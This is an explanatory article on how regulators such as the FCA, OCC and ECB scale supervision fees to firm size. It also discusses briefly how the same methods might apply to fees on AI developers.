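# How regulators scale their fees to firm size, and how the same methods would divide oversight costs among AI developers

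## How a size-based regulatory fee is calculated

A regulatory fee is a charge that a regulator collects from the firms it oversees to pay for that oversight. Banks, stockbrokers, insurers, tobacco companies and nuclear plant operators all pay such fees. Because one regulator may oversee both a two-person advice firm and a global bank, it rarely charges every firm the same amount. It picks a measure of size, such as income, assets, transactions or staff, and divides its costs among them according to that measure. Two large examples are the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Lawmakers have more recently begun to impose similar fees on online platforms and AI developers.

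### Why firms pay

A government can fund a regulator from general taxation, from the regulated industry, or from both. Under the usual test, taxpayers should fund a programme that mainly benefits the public, such as national defence, and users should fund one that mainly benefits them, such as the postal service. If a programme benefits both, both should contribute. The *User Fee Design Guide* (2008) from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, illustrates this test with a programme whose benefit goes 60% to the public, so taxes cover 60% of its cost. Three users pay 8%, 12% and 20% of the cost, according to what it costs to serve each of them.

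According to GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a bank that pays its regulator gets the right to operate in return, and also benefits from the economic stability and consumer confidence that regulation supports.

Economists also argue that when a product is safe only because a regulator watches its makers closely, its price should include the cost of that oversight. Otherwise the product looks cheaper than it is and people buy too much of it. The Productivity Commission's *Towards Levyathan?* (2023), a study of industry levies by the Australian government's independent research body, accepts this argument and a related one for industries whose failures would hurt third parties, but it argues that governments should treat such cases as exceptions. The benefit of more accurate prices has to exceed the cost of setting up, enforcing and complying with a levy, and general taxes are usually cheaper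 to collect. The Australian Taxation Office spends A$0.57 to collect A$100, while the country's agricultural levies cost an average of A$0.92 per A$100 collected and the levy on buffalo slaughter costs A$7.42.

That objection is much weaker when the payers are few and large. Australia's tax office estimates that collecting the country's levy on five big banks costs it about A$150,000 a year, compared with revenue of more than A$1.4 billion.

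Firms can pass some of a fee on to customers instead of paying it all out of profits. The share they pass on depends on how buyers and sellers in their market respond to a change in price.

### From a budget to a bill

The FCA's *How we calculate annual fees*, a guide for firms, describes the standard calculation, which has four steps.

The regulator starts with its funding requirement, the total it must collect from firms in a year to cover its running costs and any new duties the government has given it. Other income can reduce what firms owe. The FCA (2025), for example, keeps part of the fines it collects and uses the money to cut the following year's fees in most parts of the industry.

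Next the regulator splits the funding requirement among fee-blocks, which are groups of firms that do the same kind of regulated business. Each block pays a set share of the regulator's costs. The split is meant to keep mortgage brokers from paying for the supervision of investment banks. A firm with several lines of business belongs to several blocks and can owe money in each. This step gets less attention than the later ones and probably deserves more, because no later step moves money between blocks.

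For each block, the regulator then chooses a tariff base, the measure of size used to divide the block's share among its firms. The FCA uses the number of mortgages for home lenders, funds under management for portfolio managers, the number of traders for firms that deal on their own account, and annual income for financial advisers.

The last step is a division and a multiplication:

- rate = the block's share of the funding requirement ÷ the total tariff base that all firms in the block report
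- a firm's fee = the rate × that firm's own tariff base

The rate is therefore an output of the calculation, and each firm's bill depends on the size of every other firm in its block. Between 2025/26 and 2026/27, the FCA (2026) raised the amount charged to the block for firms dealing on their own account by 1.3%, while the number of traders in the block fell by 1.9%. The rate per trader rose by 3.2%, even for firms that had the same number of traders as before. The regulator also cannot know the rate until the firms have reported their size. In a March 2026 consultation paper, the FCA (2026) estimated that the rate general insurers pay on their premiums would rise by 11.4%. By July it had the insurers' actual premiums, which were higher than it had estimated, and the rate rose by 3.1%.

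Most regulators adjust this simple division. Many charge a minimum fee, a fixed sum that every firm in a group pays whatever its size. The variable fee, the part of the bill that rises with the tariff base, often starts only above a threshold. In an FCA illustration, insurance brokers pay £5 for every £1,000 of income above £100,000. A broker with an income of £500,000 would owe £2,000 (400 × £5) on top of the minimum. The FCA usually sets its thresholds so that 35% to 45% of the firms in a block pay only the minimum.

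A regulator can also divide the tariff base into bands, or ranges of size, and charge a different rate in each. The marginal rate is the charge on the next unit of the tariff base, so it can change from band to band. The effective rate is the whole bill divided by the firm's income or another measure of its size. A fee schedule is progressive if the effective rate rises with size and regressive if it falls.

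### Three firms and one bill

Suppose a regulator needs £1m a year from three firms with incomes of £1m, £9m and £90m, which total £100m. The table shows each firm's bill under six schedules, with the effective rate in brackets.

| Schedule | Firm earning £1m | Firm earning £9m | Firm earning £90m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £333,333 (33%) | £333,333 (3.7%) | £333,333 (0.37%) |
| 1% of income | £10,000 (1%) | £90,000 (1%) | £900,000 (1%) |
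| £20,000 minimum, plus 0.94% of income | £29,400 (2.9%) | £104,600 (1.2%) | £866,000 (1.0%) |
| £20,000 minimum, plus 0.97% of income above £1m | £20,000 (2.0%) | £97,526 (1.1%) | £882,474 (0.98%) |
| 2% of the first £10m, 0.75% of the rest | £20,000 (2.0%) | £180,000 (2.0%) | £800,000 (0.89%) |
| 0.5% of the first £10m, 1.125% of the rest | £5,000 (0.5%) | £45,000 (0.5%) | £950,000 (1.06%) |

Splitting the cost equally would take a third of the smallest firm's income, which would probably put it out of business. However, a flat charge does not grow when a firm sells more, so it gives no firm a reason to sell less. The Productivity Commission says a fixed levy may be more efficient than some alternatives, but warns that it could favour large incumbents over new entrants.

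A proportional charge costs each firm 1% of its income. If the regulator adds a minimum fee of £20,000 per firm, the three minimums raise £60,000 and a rate of 0.94% raises the other £940,000. The largest firm's bill falls by £34,000, and the smallest firm's nearly triples. Adding any fixed sum makes a proportional schedule regressive, because the sum is a larger share of a smaller income, and the effect shrinks as firms grow. Charging the rate only on income above £1m removes about half of the smallest firm's increase.

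Bands can make a fee schedule regressive or progressive. If the marginal rate falls from 2% to 0.75% as income rises, the middle firm fares worst compared with the proportional charge, and its bill doubles. A marginal rate that rises from 0.5% to 1.125% makes the schedule progressive. In both schedules, each rate applies only to the income inside its band. If the regulator applied the rising rates to a firm's whole income, a firm earning exactly £10m would owe £50,000 and a firm earning one pound more would owe about £112,500.

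The largest firm earns 90% of the industry's income, so even if it paid the whole £1m, its effective rate would be only 1.1%. The smallest firm's effective rate ranges from 0.5% to 33% across the same table. Under a proportional fee, a fall in the largest firm's income also raises what the others owe. If its income fell to £60m, the rate would have to rise from 1% to 1.43%, and the smallest firm would owe £14,286 instead of £10,000, though its own business had not changed.

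### Three grounds for calling a fee fair

When firms and regulators argue about which row of the table is fair, they tend to ask whether the fee is proportionate, meaning that it matches what it should reflect. They disagree about whether it should reflect the cost a firm causes, the benefit it receives or its ability to pay. American law has long mixed these standards. A 1952 statute requires federal agencies to charge fair fees and to weigh their own costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest.

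The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes close to charging licensees only what they cost to regulate, since it bills them by the hour for licensing and inspection. The FCA says its minimum fee should cover the baseline cost of regulating a firm. It also uses cost to justify its thresholds, arguing that small firms that take up none of its time should not pay for it.

Benefit is harder to measure. Food inspection protects the public from disease, and it also lets meat companies advertise their products as inspected. GAO found no good way to quantify the public's share of the benefit, so it could not say how much of the cost the companies should pay.

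Regulators usually account for ability to pay by giving small firms relief. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, may reduce its fee for certifying a vehicle engine if the full fee would exceed 1% of the projected sales that the certificate covers. In a 2015 study of ten American regulatory fees, GAO found some allowance for small payers in eight.

These grounds can conflict. GAO says that a fee based on benefit may run contrary to the payer's ability to pay. Suppose that supervising the three firms costs £100,000, £250,000 and £650,000, since even a small firm needs a file, a visit and someone to read its returns. A fee based on cost would then take 10% of the smallest firm's income, 2.8% of the middle firm's and 0.72% of the largest firm's. If the benefit of regulation is public confidence, and confidence is worth more to a firm with more sales, a fee based on benefit would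 take about 1% from each. Someone who cares most about ability to pay might choose the last row of the table, which charges the smallest firm £5,000. The smallest firm could therefore owe £100,000, £10,000 or £5,000, and supporters of each fee could call it proportionate.

Australia faced a version of this problem in 2023, when its government planned a new way of paying for biosecurity, the work of keeping foreign pests and diseases out of the country. It proposed to charge importers because they create the risk, and primary producers (farmers, fishers and foresters) because they benefit from the protection. Importers would provide 48% of the money, taxpayers 44% and primary producers 6%. The Productivity Commission pointed out that these two kinds of charge need different designs. A charge on people who create a risk should shrink as they reduce it. A charge on beneficiaries makes sense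 if they value what it buys, and the best evidence that they do is their support and a regular vote on whether to continue the charge. Primary producers generally opposed the charge, and the plan gave them no vote.

Charging by size is in practice a compromise among the three grounds, because larger firms usually need more supervision, gain more from a trusted market and can afford more. How good a compromise it is depends on the measure of size. GAO notes that the fees American banks and credit unions pay depend partly on their assets, and not directly on the time the regulator spends on each institution.

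### What makes a good tariff base

A good tariff base is hard to manipulate, already reported for some other purpose, and related to what supervision costs.

Manipulation matters more here than in an ordinary tax because the total is fixed. If a firm hides part of its base, the regulator soon makes up the shortfall by charging the other firms a higher rate. If the largest of the three firms booked £30m of its income through an affiliate beyond the regulator's reach, the smallest would pay the same extra £4,286 as if that income had disappeared. The US National Park Service had a simpler version of this problem with its fee on air tours over parks. It could not check how many flights took place, so it relied on operators to report their own, and only some of them paid.

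Firms may also change their behavior to reduce the base on which the fee is charged. Charges per trader or per transaction act as small taxes on employing traders or making transactions. The Productivity Commission considers transactions one of the less efficient things to tax, yet more than three-quarters of the 248 Australian industry levies it identified are charged on them.

Basing the fee on a figure that firms already report saves them a second set of forms and lets the regulator check their claims against that figure. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, calculates each tobacco company's fee from excise tax data.

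The link to supervisory cost is the hardest property to secure. GAO cautions that a fee set as a percentage of some base will diverge from a programme's costs if the base does not rise and fall with them. A regulator can avoid a shortfall by recalculating its rate every year to recover its total costs, but the split among firms may still not match what each costs to supervise. The FCA adjusts for this in two of its fee-blocks. It adds premiums of 25% and 65% for the larger deposit-takers, on which it concentrates its supervision. For firms that hold clients' money or assets, it takes 25% and then 50% off the rate in the upper bands.

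No common measure does well on all three tests. Income is already in a firm's accounts and is hard to falsify, but a firm can earn a lot from a business that needs little oversight. The number of traders probably tracks a trading firm's risk more closely, but the firm can lower that number by changing a few job descriptions.

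## Bank supervision fees based on assets, and how supervision costs rise with bank size

Banks in the United States have paid for their supervision according to size for more than a century. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US Treasury bureau created in 1863, supervises national banks, which hold a federal licence instead of a state one. Before 1913 the OCC's examiners earned fees, according to *Examinations And Publicity*, an account of the early Federal Reserve system. The Federal Reserve Act of that year put them on salaries and required the Comptroller to recover the cost from banks "in proportion to assets or resources" they held on the day of the examination.

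The same section of the Act used a different method for special examinations by the regional Federal Reserve banks, charging each examined bank the cost of its examination. Congress made that charge optional in 1930, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The OCC still uses both methods, charging for routine supervision by assets and for special examinations by the hour, at $137 in 2026 and $131 in 2027.

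### The OCC's schedule and three bills

The law no longer requires the OCC to charge banks in strict proportion to their assets. The OCC may also consider the kind of assets a bank holds, the scope of its activities, its financial condition and anything else the Comptroller thinks appropriate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists the asset bands but uses symbols in place of the dollar amounts, which the OCC publishes in a yearly bulletin. Banks pay twice a year on their total balance-sheet assets, including those of domestic and foreign subsidiaries. The table shows yearly fees, calculated by doubling the half-yearly amounts for 2026 in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025).

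| Total assets | Yearly charge at the bottom of the band | Yearly marginal rate per extra $1m |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2m | $4,172 | none |
| $2m to $20m | $4,172 | $164.89 |
| $20m to $100m | $7,140 | $131.91 |
| $100m to $200m | $17,692 | $85.74 |
| $200m to $1bn | $26,264 | $82.22 |
| $1bn to $2bn | $92,040 | $79.14 |
| $2bn to $6bn | $171,182 | $70.35 |
| $6bn to $20bn | $452,574 | $59.86 |
| $20bn to $40bn | $1,290,586 | $56.36 |
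| $40bn to $250bn | $2,417,866 | $55.45 |
| Over $250bn | $14,062,786 | $54.89 |

The marginal rate falls at every threshold, so the schedule is regressive. About three-quarters of the fall occurs below $1bn in assets, and the rate barely changes above $20bn.

A bank with $10bn of assets owes $452,574 for its first $6bn and $59.86 for each additional $1m, for a total of $692,006 a year. The next table gives the same calculation for banks with $100m and $1tn of assets. It also gives their bills under the OCC's 2004 schedule, which Blair and Kushmeider, economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reproduce in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (2006).

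| Total assets | 2004 bill | 2026 bill | 2004 bill per $1m of assets | 2026 bill per $1m of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $44,688 | $17,692 | $447 | $177 |
| $10bn | $1,364,370 | $692,006 | $136 | $69 |
| $1tn | $67.9m | $55.2m | $68 | $55 |

In 2026 the small bank pays 3.2 times as much per dollar of assets as the very large one, down from 6.6 times in 2004. All three bills fell over that period, even before adjusting for inflation, but the small bank's fell by 60% and the largest bank's by 19%. Part of the change is recent. For 2023 the OCC cut the rates on every bank's first $200m of assets by 40%. For 2025 it raised the rates on assets above $40bn by 16%, citing the higher cost of supervising the largest institutions, according to Banking Exchange's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to Increase Assessment Rates*. Then in September 2025 the OCC cut rates by 30% below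 $40bn and by 22% above it.

The OCC has cut its rates by another 25% for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent in 2027* (2026). If the cut applies equally to every entry in the schedule, the three banks will owe about $13,300, $519,000 and $41.4m, and the ratios between them will not change. The OCC made the cut because its surplus had grown faster than its budget needed. Unlike the FCA, the OCC publishes its rates first and collects whatever they bring in, so it takes in more than it spends when banks grow faster than its costs.

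### Surcharges and discounts

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Banks rated 3 pay a 50% surcharge, and banks rated 4 or 5 pay a 100% surcharge. The surcharge is meant to keep well-run banks from subsidising the supervision of troubled ones. A rating of 4 doubles the $10bn bank's bill to $1.38m. But the surcharge applies only to the first $250bn of assets, so the same rating adds $14.1m to the $1tn bank's $55.2m bill, an increase of 25%.

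The OCC also takes 12% off the bill of any bank whose parent company owns a larger national bank. Without the discount, two sister banks with $5bn each would owe $764,452 between them, 10% more than a single $10bn bank, because the marginal rate falls as assets rise. The discount reduces their total to $718,585, which is still 4% more than the single bank would owe.

### Why large banks got low rates

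The falling rate may reflect lower supervision costs per dollar of assets, competition between regulators, or both. An American bank can choose a national or a state licence. A state-licensed bank pays its state supervisor, but the federal agency that also examines it (the FDIC or the Federal Reserve) does not charge it, so a national bank usually pays more than a state bank of the same size. As the legal differences between the two licences narrowed, supervision fees mattered more in the choice. According to Blair and Kushmeider, 28 national banks switched to state licences in 1994 and another 15 in 1995.

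The OCC responded by cutting its fees, especially for the largest banks. When it restored its inflation adjustment in 2001, it applied the adjustment only to a bank's first $20bn of assets. In 2002 it introduced a minimum fee, which raised fees by at least 64% for banks with $2m or less in assets. Blair and Kushmeider worried that mergers were leaving fewer banks to pay fees, and that the fees from a few very complex banks might not cover the examiners' time they required.

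The 2004 fee schedule was a poor guide to the cost of supervision because it also reflected which banks could credibly threaten to leave. The gap between small and large banks' rates later narrowed, but that does not show how much of the discount for size ever reflected cost. Measuring that requires data on how supervisors spend their time.

### The European Central Bank's two groups

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised banks across the euro area since 2014. All supervised banks pay fees to cover the cost, according to the ECB's *Supervisory fees*. The ECB first sorts them into two groups. It supervises significant banks directly. National authorities handle the day-to-day supervision of less significant banks, which are mostly smaller, while the ECB oversees the system.

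In 2025 the ECB spent €659.0m supervising significant banks and €30.8m supervising less significant ones. It charged the two groups €659.1m and €30.9m, so significant banks paid about 95.5% of the total. The split works like the FCA's fee-blocks, and the two groups' charges can rise at different rates. Compared with the 2024 amounts in the ECB's *Decision (EU) 2025/507 of the European Central Bank* (2025), the charge to less significant banks rose by about 6% and the charge to significant banks by about 1%.

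Within each group, a bank pays a minimum fee and a variable fee. For significant banks, the minimum fees make up 10% of the group's total, and the banks split them equally, according to the ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* In 2025, these minimum fees came to about €66m. If 110 banks shared them, each would owe a minimum fee of roughly €600,000, whatever its size.

The variable fee depends on a bank's total assets and its total risk exposure, which weights those assets by how likely they are to lose money. A government bond adds little to risk exposure, and an unsecured business loan adds a lot. Suppose two significant banks each hold 4% of the group's assets. The first holds mostly government bonds and has 2% of the group's risk exposure, while the second lends to businesses and has 6%. If the ECB divided the remaining €593m by assets alone, each would owe €23.7m. If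 it weighted the two measures equally, the first would owe €17.8m and the second €29.7m.

The ECB bases part of its fee on risk exposure, while the OCC adds a surcharge based on examiners' ratings. Risk exposure is calculated from figures that banks report, and large banks can calculate parts of it with their own models, so it is easier to push down than total assets. Examiners' ratings are harder for banks to manipulate. But a surcharge based on them gives the regulator a financial reason to rate banks badly, which may be why the OCC designed its surcharge to bring in no extra revenue overall.

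The two regulators also treat foreign subsidiaries differently. The OCC counts them in a bank's assets. The ECB lets banking groups exclude the assets and risk exposure of subsidiaries outside the countries it covers, so that a group pays only for the part that the ECB's system supervises.

### What supervisors' hours show

The best evidence on whether cost follows size comes from the Federal Reserve, whose supervisors record the hours they spend on each institution. Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend combined those records with supervisors' ratings and balance-sheet data for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $1bn of assets. In slides published by the New York Fed, they estimate a regression of this form:

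log(hours) = 0.62 × log(assets) + an amount for the rating + other factors

The coefficient of 0.62 is an elasticity, meaning that hours rise by about 0.62% when assets rise by 1%. A company twice as large as another gets about 54% more hours (2 to the power 0.62 is 1.54), and one ten times as large gets about 4.2 times as many. Hours per dollar of assets fall by 58% with each tenfold increase in size.

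Hours also rise sharply with the rating number. The estimated coefficients, relative to a rating of 1, are 0.13 for a 2, 0.66 for a 3, 1.03 for a 4 and 1.29 for a 5. Because the equation is in logarithms, a company with a 3 gets about 93% more hours than a same-sized company with a 1, and a company with a 5 gets about 3.6 times as many. Moving from a 1 to a 3 adds about as many hours as nearly tripling the company's assets.

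The OCC's surcharges appear too small to cover the extra work, if its examiners divide their time as the Federal Reserve's do. At the Federal Reserve, a rating of 3 is associated with 70% more examiner hours than a rating of 2, and a rating of 4 with 146% more, while the OCC's surcharges for those ratings are 50% and 100%.

Hours measure how supervisors chose to spend their time, which may not match what each bank needed. Supervisors have limited time, and they may spend more of it on large banks because a large failure would do more damage. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) try to separate these influences with a structural model, a set of equations for how supervisors would divide their hours given how much an hour of work reduces risk at a bank of a given size, how much they care about risk at each bank, and how many hours they have. They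 find large economies of scale in supervisory work. They also find that supervisors give extra weight to the largest banks, especially after 2008. If so, the elasticity of 0.62 probably overstates how fast costs would rise with size under the same standard of supervision for all banks, because the largest banks are supervised to a higher standard.

After 2008 supervisors moved hours to larger banks, which appears to have increased average risk across all banks, according to the model. Eisenbach (2016) reported on the New York Fed's blog that when banks get into distress, supervisors similarly take hours away from small banks and leave the hours at large ones unchanged. A small bank that pays the same fee every year may therefore get the least supervision for it when supervisors are busiest.

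More supervision seems to reduce banks' risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The first group had less volatile earnings, and bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of their lending. They estimate that 20% more supervisory hours go with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. A limit of any fee based on size is that two banks of the same size can get different amounts of supervision, depending on which other banks are in their district.

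### What a flat rate would do

A flat rate per dollar of assets would charge large banks far more per hour of supervision than small ones. The table compares three schedules that all charge the $10bn bank its actual 2026 bill. The first uses a flat rate, the second is the OCC's own, and the third raises bills by about 0.62% for each 1% increase in assets, in line with the estimated elasticity.

| Total assets | Flat rate | OCC schedule, 2026 | In line with supervisory hours |
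|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $69,000 | $92,000 | $166,000 |
| $10bn | $692,000 | $692,000 | $692,000 |
| $100bn | $6.9m | $5.7m | $2.9m |
| $1tn | $69.2m | $55.2m | $12.0m |

Under the flat rate, the $1tn bank would pay almost six times as much per hour of supervision as the $10bn bank. The OCC charges larger banks a lower rate per dollar of assets, but its schedule is still much closer to the flat rate than to fees based on supervision hours. On this evidence, a large national bank would have little reason to call a charge proportional to assets a radical change, though it could reasonably complain that it already pays more than it costs to supervise.

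I would not put much weight on the exact numbers in the last column, though.

An hour from a specialist in trading models costs more than an hour from a junior examiner, and large banks need more specialists. The estimate covers only companies with at least $1bn of assets, so it leaves out the smallest banks. It assumes a single elasticity for all sizes and is based on holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve, not national banks supervised by the OCC. The OCC attributed its 2025 increase to the cost of supervising the largest banks, and the FCA adds premiums for its larger deposit-takers. Still, specialists would have to cost several times as much as other examiners to close a gap between $12m and $55m.

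A flat rate is still easy to defend on the ground of benefit or ability to pay.

### Whether fees buy leniency

A regulator funded by fees might be more lenient with the banks that pay the most, particularly if those banks can switch to another regulator. Kisin and Manela (2014) study this problem in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, using the thresholds in bank fee schedules where the marginal rate changes.

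It is hard to tell whether fees affect how strictly supervisors treat a bank, because banks that pay high fees are also large, and large banks differ from small ones in many other ways. A kink in the fee schedule helps to separate the effect of fees from the effect of size. Under the OCC's 2026 schedule, banks just below and just above $6bn in assets are almost the same size and owe almost the same fee, but another $1m of assets adds $70.35 to the yearly bill below the threshold and only $59.86 above it. If fees affect strictness, some measure of it, such as how much capital banks of each size hold, should also change slope at $6bn. If only size matters, the slope should not change there.

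This design applies only to banks near a threshold, so it cannot establish whether a $1tn bank gets gentler treatment than a $100m one. It can mislead if another rule starts at the same size, or if banks adjust their growth to the fee. It also needs the marginal rate to change sharply at the threshold. In the 2004 schedule the rate dropped by 35% at $40bn, but in the 2026 schedule it drops by 1.6% there and by 1% at $250bn, which is probably too little to detect anything among the largest banks.

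### Firms without a large balance sheet

Assets are a suitable basis for bank fees because most of a bank's losses come from its loans and investments. The OCC adds other charges where that link is weak. An independent trust bank manages clients' money that does not appear on its own balance sheet, so the OCC also charges it for the assets it manages. A trust bank with $50m of its own assets and $50bn of clients' assets owes $142,561 for 2026, 92% of it for the clients' assets. Independent credit card banks pay an extra charge on loans they have moved off their balance sheets.

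From September 2027 the OCC will also charge 35% less on the reserves behind stablecoins, which are digital tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value. It expects these reserves to need less supervision than ordinary bank assets because the law restricts what issuers can hold as reserves and what they can do with them, according to Coin Insider's *OCC Sets 35% Regulatory Assessment Discount for Stablecoin Reserve Assets From 2027*. If the 25% cut applies to all these fees, the 2027 charge on $50bn will be about $2.2m for an ordinary bank, $1.4m for a stablecoin issuer and $107,000 for the trust bank.

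Assets would be an even worse guide for a firm whose main risk comes from what its products can do. An AI developer that owns its data centres has a much larger balance sheet than one that rents the same computing power, though the two may release equally capable models. The elasticity of 0.62 does not carry over to such firms, because it describes how supervisory hours rise with a bank's assets. Two broader findings are more likely to apply. Cost will probably rise more slowly than size on most measures, because part of it is fixed. A firm's condition can also matter as much as its size, so a fee schedule that ignores risk will miss much of what determines the supervisor's workload.

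A new regulator could not know the right rates at the start, but it could have its staff record their hours by firm, as the Federal Reserve does, and adjust the rates later. The OCC can make this kind of adjustment for stablecoins, raising the discount to as much as 55% if experience shows that the reserves need even less supervision.

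## The FCA's fee-blocks from 2001 to 2026

The FCA adapted its fee rules, including the fee-blocks, from those of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated most of British finance from 2001 to 2013. When the government replaced the FSA, the FCA took over regulating firms' conduct, meaning how they treat customers and behave in markets. A new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over supervising the financial soundness of banks and insurers, so those firms now pay fees to both.

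Under the FSA, a block's bill could jump when a large project began and stay up afterwards. According to the FCA (2014), block A.18, for firms that arrange and advise on mortgages, paid an average of £10.4m a year in the five years to 2009/10. The FSA then started a review of the mortgage market and raised the block's share by a third, to £14.4m. The average over the next five years was £14.9m. The brokers' trade body complained that the bill had risen while the number of brokers had fallen substantially. The FCA replied that it was still putting the review's rules into effect.

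### The dispute over financial advisers

Before 2014, firms that advised on or arranged investments were in block A.12 if they held clients' money or assets and in A.13 if they did not. Holding client money brings more supervision, yet A.12 paid the lower rate. The FCA acknowledged that a firm in A.13 could in theory have cut its fee by taking on an unwanted permission to hold client money. It had no evidence that any firm had tried this, and the extra capital that such firms must hold would have cost a small adviser more than the lower fee saved.

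A block's rate is its cost to the regulator divided by its firms' total income, so a block that costs more can have a lower rate. If one block costs £30m and its firms earn £15bn between them, they pay £2 per £1,000 of income. If another costs £10m and its firms earn £2.5bn, they pay £4. A few very large firms can therefore lower the rate for everyone in their block.

In October 2013 the FCA proposed to close A.12, move its firms into a larger A.13 and create a new block, A.21, for holding client money and assets. Firms in A.21 would pay on the largest balance they had held during the year, on top of their income-based fee in A.13. This changed the tariff base for advisers and brokers that held client money, whose fees for that activity had been based on income. In the example, if the regulator merges the two blocks and moves £8m of cost to a separate charge on client money, every firm pays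 £1.83 per £1,000 of income. The second group's total bill falls from £10m to £4.6m, and the first group's rises from £30m to £35.4m.

When the FCA tested its proposal on the 2013/14 fees, it found that the change would have cut bills for 43% of the firms involved, raised them for 13% and left them unchanged for 44%. Advisers saw this as proof that they had been paying too much.

*Tyrie demands FCA consider compensating 'overcharged' advisers* (Reichman, 2014) reported that Andrew Tyrie, chairman of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the FCA at a hearing on 4 February 2014 to review its position and said the firms had a strong case for compensation. Martin Wheatley, the FCA's chief executive, answered that fees paid for a broad range of activity and not only supervision. They did, but that does not explain why firms that needed more supervision, and shared in the same general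 work, had paid less for each pound they earned.

The FCA refused to repay anyone. It said that creating a new block "will always lead to winners and losers in the short term", and that if it had overcharged some firms it had undercharged others by as much. Its total from investment intermediaries was the same either way. The FCA therefore held no surplus from the old rates and would have had to take refunds from its reserves or from other firms. This is a good argument against a refund, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the split had been wrong. The FCA said in reply to a request for information that it had not considered the effect on the two blocks until it decided to carry out its 2013 impact assessment.

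Tyrie also said that advisers' customers had paid too much. The FCA had said in *Regulatory fees and levies* (2013) that firms recover their costs from customers in the long run. If so, a refund to firms would not have reached many of the people who bore the cost.

The new blocks took effect for 2014/15, and the trade press reported a cut of almost 19% in advisers' fees, from £83.6m to £68m. Most of the cut was a reclassification, because the FCA had moved £13.4m to A.21. The two blocks together paid £81.4m, 2.7% less than before. According to COVER's *Adviser FCA fees down 19% after fee block realignment*, the earlier total had also included £3.7m for a one-off project. Excluding that project, the two blocks' combined fees rose by about 2%.

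Small advisers still saved money. The Association of Professional Financial Advisers, a trade body, calculated that a firm with £200,000 of income would pay £1,269 instead of £1,677 (APFA, April 2014).

A trade body for advisers still objected that A.13 carried 15% of the FCA's funding requirement. Four trade bodies, including the advisers', wanted the FCA to divide A.13 and two other blocks further, so that the allocation would reflect their members' type of business and whether their clients were retail or wholesale. The FCA declined, saying it could not allocate costs with reasonable accuracy to more than the 16 blocks it already had for authorised firms. It also estimated that only about £6m of A.13's £68m came from financial advisers, although they made up 55% of the firms in the block.

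The £6m figure weakens the advisers' case more than the FCA's general defence does. Most of the money came from larger brokers and arrangers, whose income held the rate down for everyone. Retail advisers in a block of their own would have had to pay for supervising many small firms. That might well have cost more than £6m, so the split they were asking for could have raised their bills.

The complaint continued. The FCA received 70 responses on its fees in the 2015 consultation, and 52 of them related to individual financial or mortgage advisers. *UK MPs query regulator over £74m financial adviser levy* (International Adviser, 2016) reports that in April 2016 Tyrie asked the FCA to justify its fees again. Ten years later, firms in A.13 pay £107.2m. The block's share of the requirement has fallen from 15.2% to 14.9%, excluding consumer credit, which the 2014/15 total also left out.

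### Why the FCA kept its blocks

During the dispute, the FCA also considered whether to keep fee-blocks. In 2013 it discussed two possible replacements with 13 trade bodies.

Under the first, the FCA would have merged the blocks for authorised firms into a single pool and charged each firm in proportion to its regulated income. Fees would no longer have depended on where the FCA did its work, or changed when it shifted its attention from one sector to another, so a firm would in effect have paid for the benefit of a well-run market.

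The second design would have sorted firms into the four categories that the FCA's supervisors used at the time and charged each category for its own supervision. Fees would have matched supervision more closely, but the FCA expected to revise the categories, and a small or medium-sized firm's fee could have changed sharply if it moved from one to another.

Trade bodies were divided, but they agreed that either design needed one measure of income that worked for banks, insurers and mortgage brokers alike. The FCA hired the accountancy firm BDO to look for one. BDO's *FCA Fees Review* (2014) compared income with other measures and found serious difficulties with income but no better common measure, so the FCA kept its fee-blocks.

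The FCA acknowledged weaknesses in its fee-blocks. It can trace only part of its spending to particular blocks, because its supervisors deal with whole firms or groups, which may sit in several blocks, and its policy and enforcement teams work across all of them. If a few firms in a sector cause trouble, the whole sector pays for the extra attention. In June 2014 APFA asked the FCA to reopen the review because of changes to pensions.

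### The 2026/27 round

The FCA set its funding requirement for 2026/27 at £788.9m. Running costs take £754.8m, and projects outside the normal budget take the other £34.1m, including £13.4m for rewriting financial rules and £9.0m for new rules on cryptoassets.

The requirement for 2026/27 rose by 0.7%, less than inflation, or by 1.6% if work on motor finance is left out of both years. The previous year's total included £6.9m for that work, which the FCA collected from a special block of 44 lenders. It is collecting nothing for motor finance in 2026/27 and will consult in 2027 on how to recover what it spends.

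The FCA next deducts the fines it keeps. It kept £72.4m from 2025/26, which reduced the amount firms must pay to £716.5m. Portfolio managers get 28.8% off their fees, mortgage brokers 20.7% and advisers 6.0%, while consumer credit firms get no discount. A firm that paid a penalty gets no share of its own penalty back.

The FCA then divides the £788.9m among the blocks. For running costs and existing projects it mostly repeats the previous year's split, which helps explain why the advisers' share has barely changed since 2014. The table shows the main blocks and their final rates, from the FCA's *Periodic Fees (2026/2027) and Other Fees Instrument 2026* (2026).

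| Fee-block | Allocation | Firms | Tariff base and total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit-takers (A.1) | £102.7m | 653 | Eligible liabilities (broadly, deposits), £4,200bn | £16.09 to £26.55 per £1m |
| Life insurers (A.4) | £59.6m | 126 | Premiums, £184bn, and liabilities to policyholders, £1,742bn | £194.30 and £13.68 per £1m |
| Portfolio managers (A.7) | £61.5m | 2,542 | Funds under management, £13,981bn | £4.51 per £1m |
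| Firms dealing on their own account (A.10) | £70.5m | 558 | Traders, 8,242 | £8,922.80 each |
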